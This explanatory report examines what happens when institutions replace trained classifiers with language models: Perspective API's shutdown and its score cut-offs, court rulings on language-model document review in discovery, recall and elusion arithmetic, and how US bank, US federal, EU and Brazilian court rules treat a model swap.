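Some of these updates were probably improvements. An early version scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, and slurs and coded insults change over the years, so a classifier has to change too. But a publisher that held back comments above a fixed score would have started to let more comments through without deciding to. A classifier's results are reproducible only while someone keeps the trained network unchanged, and Perspective's users had no way to request an older version. So Wang and colleagues' contrast between the two kinds of tool is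 too simple for classifiers that institutions rent.

Test results for Perspective didn't always hold for new uses of the same tool either. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which no threshold gave Perspective an F1 above 33% for political incivility. The people who labelled the tweets were looking for something different, though similar-sounding, from the rudeness Perspective was trained to detect.

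### Why the old cut-off can't be copied

Perspective API closes on 31 December 2026. The notice on its website says there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and offers no direct help with migration. Many customers have a cut-off score written into their settings. The default in the news-comment software Coral was 0.8. The suggested cut-offs in the plugin for Discourse, which runs online forums, were 0.85 for warning people before they post and 0.9 for alerting moderators. Researchers often used 0.5 or 0.7.

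Even for Perspective, these numbers are hard to interpret. Its documentation, quoted in a discussion on GitHub, explains that a score of 0.8 means 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this, because Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose a score s is the true probability of toxicity in such a collection. On a forum where a share π of comments is toxic, and the comments are otherwise similar, the probability becomes:

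sπ / [sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π)]

With s = 0.8 and π = 0.05, this gives 17%. A cut-off of 0.8 could therefore flag many harmless comments on a polite forum and far fewer on a hostile one. Moderators found a workable cut-off by trial and error, and it suits only their forum and the version of Perspective they used at the time.

A language model's score comes from a different process and usually a different definition, since the prompt may describe the forum's rules instead of what makes people leave a discussion. Suppose Perspective scores 200 of a forum's 10,000 daily comments at 0.9 or higher, and a language model scores 700 that high (invented numbers). Keeping the old cut-off would more than triple the moderators' work. People would have to label a sample of the extra 500 comments to find out whether they were abusive.

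Some forums are already replacing trained classifiers directly with language models. In the support thread for the Discourse plugin, users who asked what to do about the closure were told to switch to Discourse's language-model tools, which can follow each community's own rules. One user who had found Gemini Flash 2.0 inadequate for their community was told to try a newer version. The thread contains no measurements of either tool.

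A cut-off doesn't carry over to another hosted classifier either. When OpenAI upgraded its free moderation service to a model based on GPT-4o, it also recalibrated the scores to reflect how likely a text is to belong in a category. This probably made the scores more useful, but customers needed to check their old cut-offs. Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI can again change the model behind the service's standard name, "omni-moderation-latest".

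A replacement will also have its own weaknesses. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A publisher that sent Hindi comments to human moderators for this reason can't assume that a language model has the same weakness, or that it does well in the languages where Perspective did.

Publishers can run both tools on the same comments until the end of December. After that, nobody will be able to score new comments with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so later researchers can still compare a successor with it. Those scores include Perspective's mistakes, so a language model that matched them perfectly would also give that Hindi insult a 0.10.

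## Can courts judge language-model document review by the rules for older classifiers?

A publisher that leaves Perspective API can decide how much to test its next tool, but a party to a lawsuit has less freedom because its opponent can ask a judge to intervene. Each side in a US lawsuit must search its files and hand over relevant documents that the other side requests. US lawyers call this discovery, and English lawyers call it disclosure. Companies often use classifiers to search large collections, and judges have ruled on their use since 2012. In July 2026 a US judge applied the same rules to a language model.

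### Training a classifier on lawyers' decisions

Technology-assisted review (TAR) uses software to decide which documents a party must hand over. In the original method, lawyers label a sample of documents, the seed set, as relevant or not. A classifier learns from those labels and scores the remaining documents.

In a later version, continuous active learning, the classifier keeps training throughout the review. It sends its highest-scoring documents to human reviewers, learns from their labels and rescores the remaining documents. The review ends when new batches contain few relevant documents, and nobody reads the documents that are left. The party hands over what the reviewers marked relevant, apart from privileged material such as legal advice. A relevant document can therefore be missed because the classifier never sent it to a reviewer or because a reviewer wrongly rejected it.

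In 2012, Andrew Peck, then a magistrate judge in New York, wrote the first US opinion approving technology-assisted review (TAR), *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. He approved it for suitable large cases, provided that lawyers used a reasonable process with quality control. He wrote that lawyers no longer had to worry about being the "guinea pig". Three years later, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, he called it "black letter law", or settled law, that courts would permit a party to use TAR. According to Mills's *The Use of AI in Disclosure*, the High Court in England endorsed TAR in 2016 in a case where both sides wanted it, and ordered it later that year in a case where they disagreed.

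These rulings did not settle how much a party has to reveal about its classifier. Peck noted in *Rio Tinto* that courts were split on this.

### A written prompt in place of a seed set

Most of the recent disputes and studies involve Relativity aiR for Review, a tool that uses a language model. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Ruling (Disclosure)* (2025) summarises how it works, based on evidence from a consultant for one of the parties. Lawyers write a prompt that describes the case and defines relevance, much like the protocol they would give to human reviewers. They test the prompt on a small sample that people have already labelled and revise it until it works well enough, then run it on the whole collection. Each document gets a score from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (very relevant), or 0 if the tool couldn't process it, along with a short explanation and citations to the text.

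Lawyers had been writing such protocols for years. *Beyond the Bar*, an early study that used GPT-4 in a live case, examined whether a protocol could guide the software directly, without labelled training data. People still label some documents under this method, but to test the prompt. A wrong label therefore doesn't train the tool to repeat the mistake, though it could lead a lawyer to make the prompt worse.

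### Schulte v. LinkedIn

LinkedIn Premium subscribers sued the company in 2022, alleging that it had monopolised professional social networking and overcharged them. On 15 May 2026 LinkedIn gave them 25 search strings and said it would run Relativity aiR on the documents that matched. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* reports that, when the plaintiffs asked for details, LinkedIn said it had used no seed or training set, the tool would make the final relevance decisions, and people would check samples from each category. The searches had left 204,444 documents for the tool to review.

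The plaintiffs asked the court to ban the keyword searches, to make LinkedIn run the tool on all the files of 19 employees, and to make the company disclose its elusion estimates, error rate and the number of people checking the results. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests in an order entered on 1 July 2026.

Beeler found that the plaintiffs had objected to keyword searches in general without showing that these 25 strings were too narrow. Two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, so running the tool on everything would have been a heavy burden. But she ordered the two sides to discuss the strings and let the plaintiffs return to court if they couldn't agree.

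eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes at length the judge's two reasons for refusing the plaintiffs' request for the error figures. First, the parties' existing agreement on electronic documents required LinkedIn only to disclose that it would use TAR. The judge treated Relativity aiR as "a form of Technology Assisted Review", so LinkedIn had already met that requirement. Second, courts discourage "discovery on discovery", or demands for evidence about how the other side searched. A party seeking such evidence must identify a "specific deficiency" in what it received, and the plaintiffs had pointed only to the size of the collection.

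This puts plaintiffs in a difficult position, because only the party that holds the rejected documents can measure elusion. To get the figures that would reveal a gap, they must first find other evidence of it. An email may refer to an attached report that never arrived, or a regulator may have published a letter that the company failed to hand over, but a weak search can also leave no such evidence.

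### What the order decided

In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, former judge Peck and a colleague at his law firm (2026) call *Schulte* the first federal decision to accept a language model's final decisions on relevance, and they see it as an extension of *Da Silva Moore*. The headline goes further than the order, because the plaintiffs never challenged LinkedIn's plan to let the tool make those decisions and Beeler did not have to rule on a dispute about it. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) notes that she did not say she was approving the use of AI.

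The order also binds no other court. In January 2026, the law firm Winston & Strawn had written in *Guardrails Before Greenlights* that no authority had yet declared this use of generative AI reasonable. *Schulte* only partly fills that gap, because the judge merely saw no reason to object on her own initiative. A judge who hears a challenge with expert evidence could decide differently.

Lawyers disagree about how new LinkedIn's method was. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) says TAR presumes that an attorney decides on each document. ComplexDiscovery replies that classifiers have been excluding documents that nobody read since the *Da Silva Moore* era. Each is partly right, because the software in an active-learning review could already reject a document without human involvement, but a person had to accept each one. LinkedIn's tool both accepted and rejected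 documents, taking over work that classifiers and first-level reviewers have usually shared. The keyword searches were still used. The accounts of the case give no earlier error rate to compare the tool with.

### Gormsen v. Meta

The UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal had considered the same tool six months earlier, in a claim on behalf of about 46.6 million Facebook users. The sides were reversed in that case, with the claimant wanting AI used on Meta's documents and Meta doubting that such tools could handle a case so large and complex.

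On 16 December 2025 the tribunal declined to require or forbid any tool. It left the choice to a "Designated Solicitor", a lawyer on Meta's side with a personal duty to the tribunal to ensure the search is done properly. Mills reports that the tribunal did not consider AI "experimental" when it supplements human review, or tools that rely heavily on AI "generally inappropriate" when people apply stringent checks. The tribunal also took Meta's doubts about scale seriously.

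Under the claimant's proposal, people would read every document that the tool scored as relevant or failed to process. A classifier would rank the borderline documents, and people would read those until few relevant ones seemed likely to remain. Documents scored as not relevant would get only a limited check. ComplexDiscovery describes this as a step short of what LinkedIn did, which is true for the documents the tool accepts. But an opponent worries about the documents it wrongly rejects, and most of those would probably go unread under either method.

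The Competition Appeal Tribunal expects more safeguards around the tool than Beeler did, including a written protocol, logs of who reviewed what, and quality control. Meta must be ready to show the tribunal the protocol, and the Designated Solicitor and someone from Meta must both sign statements verifying the search. These safeguards apply whether reviewers use a language model, a classifier or neither, and they don't depend on what the two sides agreed years earlier.

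The two cases also differ on cost. The tribunal accepted that cheaper review might change how large a search is reasonable, but noted that AI tools also require money and staff. In *Schulte*, the cost of processing, storing and checking several terabytes still counted against a larger search.

### What an elusion rate leaves out

The elusion rate that the plaintiffs wanted would not have told them much on its own. Suppose a party runs a tool on N documents and the tool flags F of them with precision p. If e is the elusion rate, the tool's recall is:

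recall = F × p / [F × p + (N − F) × e]

The table applies this to two invented cases with 200,000 documents each. Precision is 80% and elusion is 1% in both.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents flagged | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| Relevant documents among them | 32,000 | 1,600 |
| Documents not flagged | 160,000 | 198,000 |
| Relevant documents among them | 1,600 | 1,980 |
| Recall | 95% | 45% |

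In case B, the tool misses more than half of the relevant documents. Its elusion rate looks good only because relevant documents are rare, at 1.8% of the collection. Even a tool that flagged nothing would have an elusion rate of 1.8%.

The estimate is also uncertain, because lawyers check only a sample of the rejected documents. If they read 2,401 of them and find 24 relevant ones, the true elusion rate probably lies between 0.6% and 1.4%. Recall would then be between 93% and 97% in case A, and between 37% and 57% in case B.

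Active-learning reviews can also overstate recall when the calculation ignores reviewers' mistakes. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates this with a collection of five million documents. Reviewers accept 250,000 documents and reject 750,000, and nobody reads the other four million. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 of them are relevant, which puts recall at 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. But samples of the reviewed documents show that reviewers wrongly rejected 300,000 and wrongly accepted 25,000. After correcting for these mistakes, the reviewers found 225,000 of 605,000 relevant documents, a recall of 37%.

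ACEDS cites a 2024 study in which Maura Grossman, a leading researcher on TAR, and four colleagues compared the two ways of estimating recall in a real review. In one instance, the elusion-based method gave an estimate of 91%, while sampling all the groups gave 55%.

When a tool makes every decision itself, as LinkedIn's did, reviewers don't reject a separate set of documents, so all the mistaken rejections are among the documents the tool rejected. This makes elusion more useful than it is in an active-learning review, as long as the party also reports precision and the number of documents flagged. LinkedIn had people checking samples from every category, so it could probably have calculated its recall.

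Even then, the figure would cover only the 204,444 documents that matched a search string. If the strings had matched half of the relevant documents and the tool had found 90% of those, LinkedIn would have found 45% of them overall. The plaintiffs' complaint about keyword searches therefore mattered at least as much as their complaint about the tool.

Courts have already ruled on how to test older classifiers. In April 2025, the judge in a large case about insulin prices rejected a defendant's plan to check its classifier with an elusion sample alone. She required samples from the full collection, following a method that another court had ordered in 2018. That dispute was about the testing method, whereas the plaintiffs in *Schulte* wanted to see results. A court can require a sound test without making the company share the results, but then the other side has to trust that the company ran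 the test properly.

### Other ways to get evidence

The day after *Schulte* appeared on the docket, another judge in the same district reached a different result in a case about an ordinary classifier. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) suspected that Uber's reviewers were rejecting too many documents, because they had marked only about 10% as relevant. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 documents that its reviewers had marked as not relevant in the seed set used to train the classifier. The FTC could then check the labels and ask the court to order retraining if they were wrong.

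Uber argued that its training documents were protected "work product" because they revealed its lawyers' thinking. Hixson replied that, by this reasoning, the documents Uber had marked as relevant would also be protected, and no review would ever produce any documents. He refused the FTC's other request, to raise the recall target from 75% to 85%, because the deadline was 11 days away, so Uber's review could miss a quarter of the relevant documents and still meet its target.

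Hixson's remedy would not work on LinkedIn's tool, which had no seed set. The nearest equivalent is the prompt, but a prompt is a lawyer's own description of the case, so the work-product argument is much stronger for it than it was for Uber's documents. Berman and colleagues say it is an open question whether courts will order parties to disclose prompts or the model's explanation for each document. A simpler remedy would be a random sample of the documents the tool rejected, which any tool can provide. Uber had suggested drawing the 300 documents from its classifier's output, but Hixson chose the seed set, partly because Uber could supply those documents sooner.

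The parties can also agree on disclosure in advance. On 7 July a third judge in the district entered a protocol that both sides had negotiated in *James v. Cerebras*. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), each side must disclose the model and version it uses, every prompt, and any filtering before the AI review. Each side must also report prompt changes within three business days and sample the rejected documents at a 95% confidence level, with a margin of error of two percentage points and an expected elusion rate of no more than 3%.

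Most of these terms are useful, but the 3% limit on elusion is weak. At that rate, recall would be 87% in case A and 21% in case B. An elusion limit protects the other side only if the parties also set a recall target.

ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) presents the judges in *Cerebras* and *Schulte* as leaning opposite ways on whether AI review is a kind of technology-assisted review (TAR). The two cases conflict less than that suggests, because the judge in *Cerebras* was approving undisputed terms. The article's practical advice is still good. The *Schulte* parties negotiated their protocol in 2023 and never tried to amend it for AI review, so a short clause about TAR decided how much LinkedIn had to disclose.

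### How well do the tools find documents?

Published results for language-model document review are fairly good, which gives some support to applying the old rules. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues compared Relativity aiR's labels with those of human reviewers on 1,600 documents from a company's past legal matter. An advance excerpt reported 89% recall and 85% precision, while the version published in 2026 reports 83.9% recall and 84.7% precision. Either recall figure would meet Uber's 75% target. Results were more mixed when the tool had to identify which legal issue a document concerned, and depended on how subtle the issue was.

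In June 2026 Keeling and other colleagues at the law firm Redgrave published a harder test, which Cameron examines closely in *Gen AI TAR*. The test compared a review using Relativity aiR with one using an active-learning classifier and 24 reviewers. Both covered 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. A document was relevant only if it showed compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. An expert who didn't know either result labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant.

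The language model found 88% of the relevant documents and the team with the classifier found 64%. With only 73 relevant documents in the sample, the true figures could be anywhere from about 78% to 93% for the model and 53% to 74% for the team, but even these ranges don't overlap. The model flagged more irrelevant documents. It needed 18 hours of one lawyer's time, compared with 1,123 hours for the team. (ACEDS mistakenly attributes the 64% to the language model.)

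The team had estimated recall at 100% from an elusion check, in which a sample of the documents set aside by the classifier contained nothing relevant. The check didn't cover the documents that reviewers had read, so it couldn't detect relevant ones they had wrongly rejected. The study is therefore good evidence that a language model can outperform a team of first-level reviewers, but much weaker evidence that it finds documents better than a trained classifier, since reviewers seem to account for most of the missed documents.

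Relativity sells both tools in the comparison, and Keeling calls the study independent in *Results Are In*, a post on the company's own blog. The results cover one archive, one definition of relevance and one team, and a better-trained team might have closed much of the gap.

### Is a sample enough?

Arnold & Porter, another law firm, argues for using the same rules for both in *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026). It regards generative AI as one more predictive engine that fits the existing process of defining the review, training the model, classifying the documents and checking the results. Prompt writing replaces the training step, but the check works the same way. If people label a random sample of the whole collection, they can estimate recall and precision without knowing how the tool works. For the same reason, an institution that replaces a tool can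 reuse its labelled test documents, though not its old scores.

Critics object that the same prompt can give materially different results an hour later (Cameron, *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*). This matters less than it seems for a single finished review, because the labels are fixed once the tool has labelled every document. Checking a sample then measures how accurate those labels are, however the tool produced them.

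The objection is stronger when a party adds documents later. A sample from the first batch is weak evidence about a second batch if the supplier has updated the model or someone has edited the prompt in between. The *Cerebras* terms on model versions and prompt changes would expose either change, while under the *Schulte* protocol LinkedIn could apparently make both without telling anyone.

Another objection is that recall measures whether a tool found the right documents, not whether it understood them. This doesn't undermine a recall figure for yes-or-no decisions on relevance, which is what LinkedIn used its tool for. In his review of the Redgrave study, Cameron accepts that AI can apply a complex definition to a yes-or-no question. He points to other uses where the objection does apply: summaries, explanations of why a document is privileged, and choices about which witnesses look important.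 Lawyers can often get these from the same software, but no recall figure covers them.

Language-model review also lacks an independent benchmark. Before courts accepted TAR, researchers ran blind comparisons of different tools in a series called the TREC Legal Track. Grossman told Cameron's publication that lawyers have started using generative AI without such tests. A benchmark would help a law firm choose a tool, but good results on public documents wouldn't prove that a prompt worked in a particular lawsuit. A sample from the case itself is better evidence of that. The more serious weakness in the argument for applying the same rules to both is that the other side often never sees the sample, as in *Schulte*.

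Sampling also depends on the person who labels the sample. In the Redgrave study, the researchers later showed the expert the model's reasoning on documents he had marked as not relevant. He relabeled ten as relevant and six more as borderline. If he was right about the ten, his first labels had missed 12% of the relevant documents. Counting those ten as relevant would barely change the model's recall, at about 89% (74 of 83), but would raise its precision.

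He may also have been swayed by a persuasive explanation. Cameron notes that no second expert checked the changes, and that the researchers never tested whether the model's explanations could lead him to drop a correct "relevant" label. Lawyers who check a sample should therefore label each document before they read the model's explanation, and record any label they change afterwards. Otherwise a high score may partly measure how convincing the explanations are.

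## What do regulators require when a model is replaced?

A well-drawn sample can show whether a new tool works, but whether an institution must take one before it switches depends on who regulates it.

| Regime | Does replacing a tool trigger a new assessment? | Who carries it out? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banks, when the new tool is a trained classifier | Generally, before first use | The bank or an outside party | No |
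| US banks, when the new tool is a language model | Only if the bank decides it should | The bank | No |
| US federal agencies | Yes, if the use is "high-impact" | The agency | Yes, but agencies can grant waivers |
| European Union | Yes, if the use is "high-risk" | The provider, which may be the institution itself | Yes, once the high-risk duties apply |
| Brazilian courts | Yes, but an impact assessment only for high-risk uses | The court | Yes, except for the Supreme Court |

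### US banks under the 2011 guidance

Banks use models to score loan applications, detect suspicious payments and sort customer messages. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of such models. The guidance is usually called SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve reference number. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017.

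The guidance centered on "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve described as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Banks were expected to validate a model before using it, review it at least once a year and validate any material change. The guidance came closest to covering replacement in a passage on adjusted models, which said banks should compare the original and adjusted versions with actual outcomes. If the adjusted version did no better, the bank was to expect more work before making the switch.

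This was guidance, not law, but examiners "long treated [it] as if it carried the force of law", according to the law firm Davis Polk. A bank that replaced one classifier with another therefore knew that, in practice, it had to have the new one validated by people independent of its developers.

### The 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, sets out most of the differences below.

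| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to | Banks with over $1 billion in assets | Banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods in general | Complex quantitative methods, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
| Validation | Detailed procedures, including the comparison of original and adjusted versions | The same main components, with few procedures |
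| Who validates | People independent of the developers, with detail on reporting lines and pay | Anyone with enough expertise and objectivity |
| Consequence of ignoring it | Criticism from examiners | No criticism for non-compliance alone |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The consultancy Management Solutions (2026) finds no size threshold in the 2011 text. The $1 billion figure came later, when the FDIC adopted the text.

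Suppose a large bank uses a trained classifier to find customer messages that report fraud. The principles in SR 26-2 apply to AI models that are neither generative nor "agentic" (able to take actions by themselves), so they cover this classifier. If the bank buys a better classifier, it would generally validate the new one before first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should consider limiting the classifier's use or monitoring it more closely. If the bank wants to use the scores for another purpose, such as deciding which customers to refund, sound practice includes considering further analysis of the new use.

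If the bank replaces the classifier with a language model, the guidance no longer covers the task, because a footnote excludes generative AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The exclusion depends only on the kind of software, so it applies even though the customers are the same and a missed fraud report does as much harm as before.

The footnote doesn't define generative AI, and some tools are hard to classify. A language model fine-tuned to return only "fraud" or "other" still produces its answer as text, while a decision model such as Jev returns only probabilities. A bank could reasonably argue either that Jev is covered or that it isn't.

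The exclusion also matters less when a bank replaces something other than a trained classifier. SR 26-2 doesn't count a clerk's judgment as a model, nor does it count fixed rules such as a scripted chatbot or a keyword list. Tasks done in these ways were already outside the guidance, so only replacing a trained classifier with a language model takes a task out of it.

### How much does the exclusion matter?

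Whether a bank keeps or replaces its classifier may matter very little legally. SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, so a bank that keeps its classifier can also skip validation without being criticised for that alone. Even a bank that follows the guidance can treat a low-stakes model as immaterial, and may then only need to list it and monitor its performance.

The exclusion probably has more effect on how a bank organises its work. Orrick notes that the old guidance led banks to spend heavily on validation cycles and documentation, so large banks have teams that test whatever is on their list of models. If a bank's policy copies the new definition, a language model may never be added to that list.

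Banks also have duties that don't depend on the guidance. The agencies can still act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. A lender in the US must give an applicant specific reasons for refusing credit, whether a classifier, a language model or a person made the assessment. These duties give a bank good reason to test a tool that affects loans, but they mostly take effect after something has gone wrong.

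The footnote that excludes generative AI from the guidance also says that a bank's own risk management practices should determine suitable controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover. A bank therefore can't treat the exclusion as permission to have no controls, but it can decide which controls to use, including whether to compare the language model with the classifier it replaces.

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, accepts that the 2011 framework suited language models badly but objects that the agencies removed it without providing another. It warns that examiners will still want to know how a bank tests its generative AI. It also cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that SR 11-7 was a "rule", and suggests that the new guidance may carry similar weight.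 This argument is weak because the GAO made its finding under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send their rules to Congress and defines "rule" broadly enough to include many non-binding documents.

As warned, bank examiners had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations by June 2026, according to a Reuters story relayed in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September, state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that their examiners may use.

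### The OCC's framework for examiners

In November 2026 the OCC (2026) issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Following a September executive order, the OCC uses the term "Super Intelligence", which covers everything previously called AI.

The OCC's framework comes closer than SR 26-2 to covering replacement by a language model. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may assess each use before deployment and again when a material change occurs. It may also record what the system is and is not designed to do and which data it can access. Privacy reviews may need repeating when the model, its supplier, the data or the purpose changes.

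The framework sets no expectations for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not expected to use it to assess themselves. Still, a bank that knows the examiners' questions in advance will probably prepare answers. A bank that has never compared its new tool with the old one would not have broken a rule, but it would have trouble answering an examiner who asked about the comparison.

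More guidance may follow. In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI, "in the near future", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The request was still only planned in July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and it appears not to have come out by early December. It would only collect opinions, so new guidance would take longer.

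Regulators are further along with separate guidance on suppliers. They have extended the deadline for comments on the proposal to 16 December 2026 (Newsroom America, *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). The guidance is relevant because most banks would rent a language model rather than build one, and the supplier can then change or withdraw it. Like the other documents, the guidance will not be binding.

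### US federal agencies

Federal agencies have firmer rules, but only for some uses. The White House budget office, OMB, directed agencies in April 2025 to follow minimum practices for high-impact AI (Memorandum M-25-21). AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people. The consultancy ML Strategies lists examples including civil rights, health and safety, and access to housing, credit and employment.

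For a high-impact use, an agency must follow the practices that Veterans Affairs had to apply to its Ambient AI Scribe, including a test before deployment, and must also give the people affected a way to appeal. These duties depend on the use, so they still apply when the agency replaces the tool. An agency that swaps a classifier for a language model in such a use must test the language model before deploying it. The agency runs this test itself and doesn't need outside approval.

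The memorandum binds agencies as an instruction from within the executive branch. An agency that can't meet the minimum practices is supposed to stop using the AI, but according to the National Law Review, agencies can waive requirements when they have a justification.

Whether the minimum practices apply can depend on the words "principal basis". Suppose an agency uses a classifier that automatically rejects some applications for housing aid, so its output is clearly the principal basis for those decisions. The agency then replaces it with a language model that summarises each application and recommends an outcome, and an official signs the decision. The agency could argue that the official's judgment is now the principal basis and that the minimum practices no longer apply. But an official who reads 200 summaries a day may accept nearly every recommendation.

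Agencies have already removed the high-risk label from some AI uses by arguing that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The earlier rules were broader and covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compares the lists of AI uses that agencies published for 2024 and 2025. Of the uses labeled high-risk under the earlier rules that Brookings could match across the two years, 175 kept a high-risk label and 32 lost it. Agencies gave the "principal basis" reason in more than half of those 32 cases.

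The downgraded uses included machine learning that helps FBI field offices prioritise threats. The reason for the downgrade is understandable, because an agent decides what to do about each threat. But a threat that the tool ranks too low may not reach an agent in time for anyone to correct the mistake. Triage tools generally have this weakness, and many of the classifiers that institutions want to replace do triage.

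Compliance also looks poor. Agencies listed 445 high-impact uses in 2025, 12.3% of the total. Brookings found that more than 85% of those already deployed lacked some of the required information about managing risks. Agencies may have tested these tools without reporting it. They had 365 days from the memorandum's release to document compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, so some of the 2025 entries predate the deadline. But without the missing information, outsiders can't tell whether anyone tested a replacement.

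The lists of AI uses leave out AI that agencies deployed through DOGE, so they wouldn't show the tools that flagged veterans' contracts and humanities grants. The minimum practices also don't apply to a general-purpose tool that an agency never classed as high-impact, such as the Veterans Affairs chat tools.

### The European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most detailed rules on changes to a tool. It lists high-risk uses, including screening job applicants, deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, and helping judges research and interpret facts and law. The "provider", usually the company that supplies the system, must assess it before release against requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For these three uses, providers do this assessment themselves. The institution that uses the system, the "deployer",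 has lighter duties.

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same institution goes on using it. A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documents.

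A court registry that sorts filings by type would probably never reach that point. The Act exempts systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, and its introductory text gives sorting incoming documents into categories as an example. A language model that does the same sorting with a fixed prompt should qualify too. But if the registry also uses the model to assess whether an appeal meets the legal test for admission, the model is helping to apply the law to a case. That is a high-risk use, so the court would need an assessment that it didn't need for the classifier.

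The court might have to do that assessment itself. A deployer takes on the provider's duties in any of these situations:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

A court that adopts an ordinary office chat tool for assessing appeals becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original supplier must normally cooperate and hand over the necessary information, but not if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The court could then be responsible for documenting a system whose workings it has no right to inspect. Institutions should therefore read the supplier's terms before using a tool for a new purpose.

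The Act is less clear about a request that one employee types without approval. If the housing agency's manager asks a chat tool which tenants will fall behind on their rent, and the agency uses the answers to decide who keeps a benefit, the agency has probably changed the tool's purpose. A single question whose answer nobody uses probably doesn't change the purpose. The Act sets no dividing line between these cases.

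A provider can plan for a supplier's updates in its original assessment, and those updates then don't count as substantial modifications. An unplanned update counts if it affects compliance, for instance by making the system too inaccurate. But the provider may need to retest the system to find out, and could easily miss a problem if it waits for evidence of one before retesting.

Public bodies that deploy high-risk systems must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. In similar cases they may rely on an earlier assessment, but they must update any part that is out of date. When a model is replaced, it is reasonable to reuse facts about the people affected and the harm a mistake could do to them, but not the old tool's error rates.

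Companies that breach these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether to fine its public bodies.

The EU AI Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for suppliers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The start date for the duties on listed high-risk uses is less settled. The original text set it at 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. An institution should check which date applies to it before planning a replacement.

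High-risk systems already in use by the start date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An employer can therefore keep an old classifier for screening applicants without a new assessment, but would need one for a language model that replaced it. This protects applicants from an untested new tool, but also gives the employer a reason to keep a bad classifier.

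### Brazil's courts

Brazil has AI rules written specifically for its courts. The National Council of Justice (CNJ) approved Resolution 615/2025 in February 2025 to replace 2020 rules that did not cover AI-written drafts of decisions. Itabira Online, a Brazilian news site, reported that 62 courts were then using 63 AI systems, mainly to find similar cases and classify documents. Slightly more than ten of at least 140 AI projects were for drafting. Most of the tools that courts might now replace are therefore narrow.

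Each court must determine a tool's level of risk, and high-risk tools need an impact assessment. The resolution's annex treats classifying documents and drafting supporting texts as low-risk, provided a judge supervises the drafting and settles the final version. A court that replaces a classifier with a language model that also drafts must therefore rate the new tool's risk, but it may well rate it low again and not need an impact assessment. It would need one if the tool began to draw conclusions about how the law applies to a case.

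Regardless of the technology, the resolution bans some uses, such as ranking people by their social situation or assessing their personality to predict crime. A national committee of 15 members, including representatives of the bar, prosecutors and public defenders, can revise the risk categories and review tools on the market.

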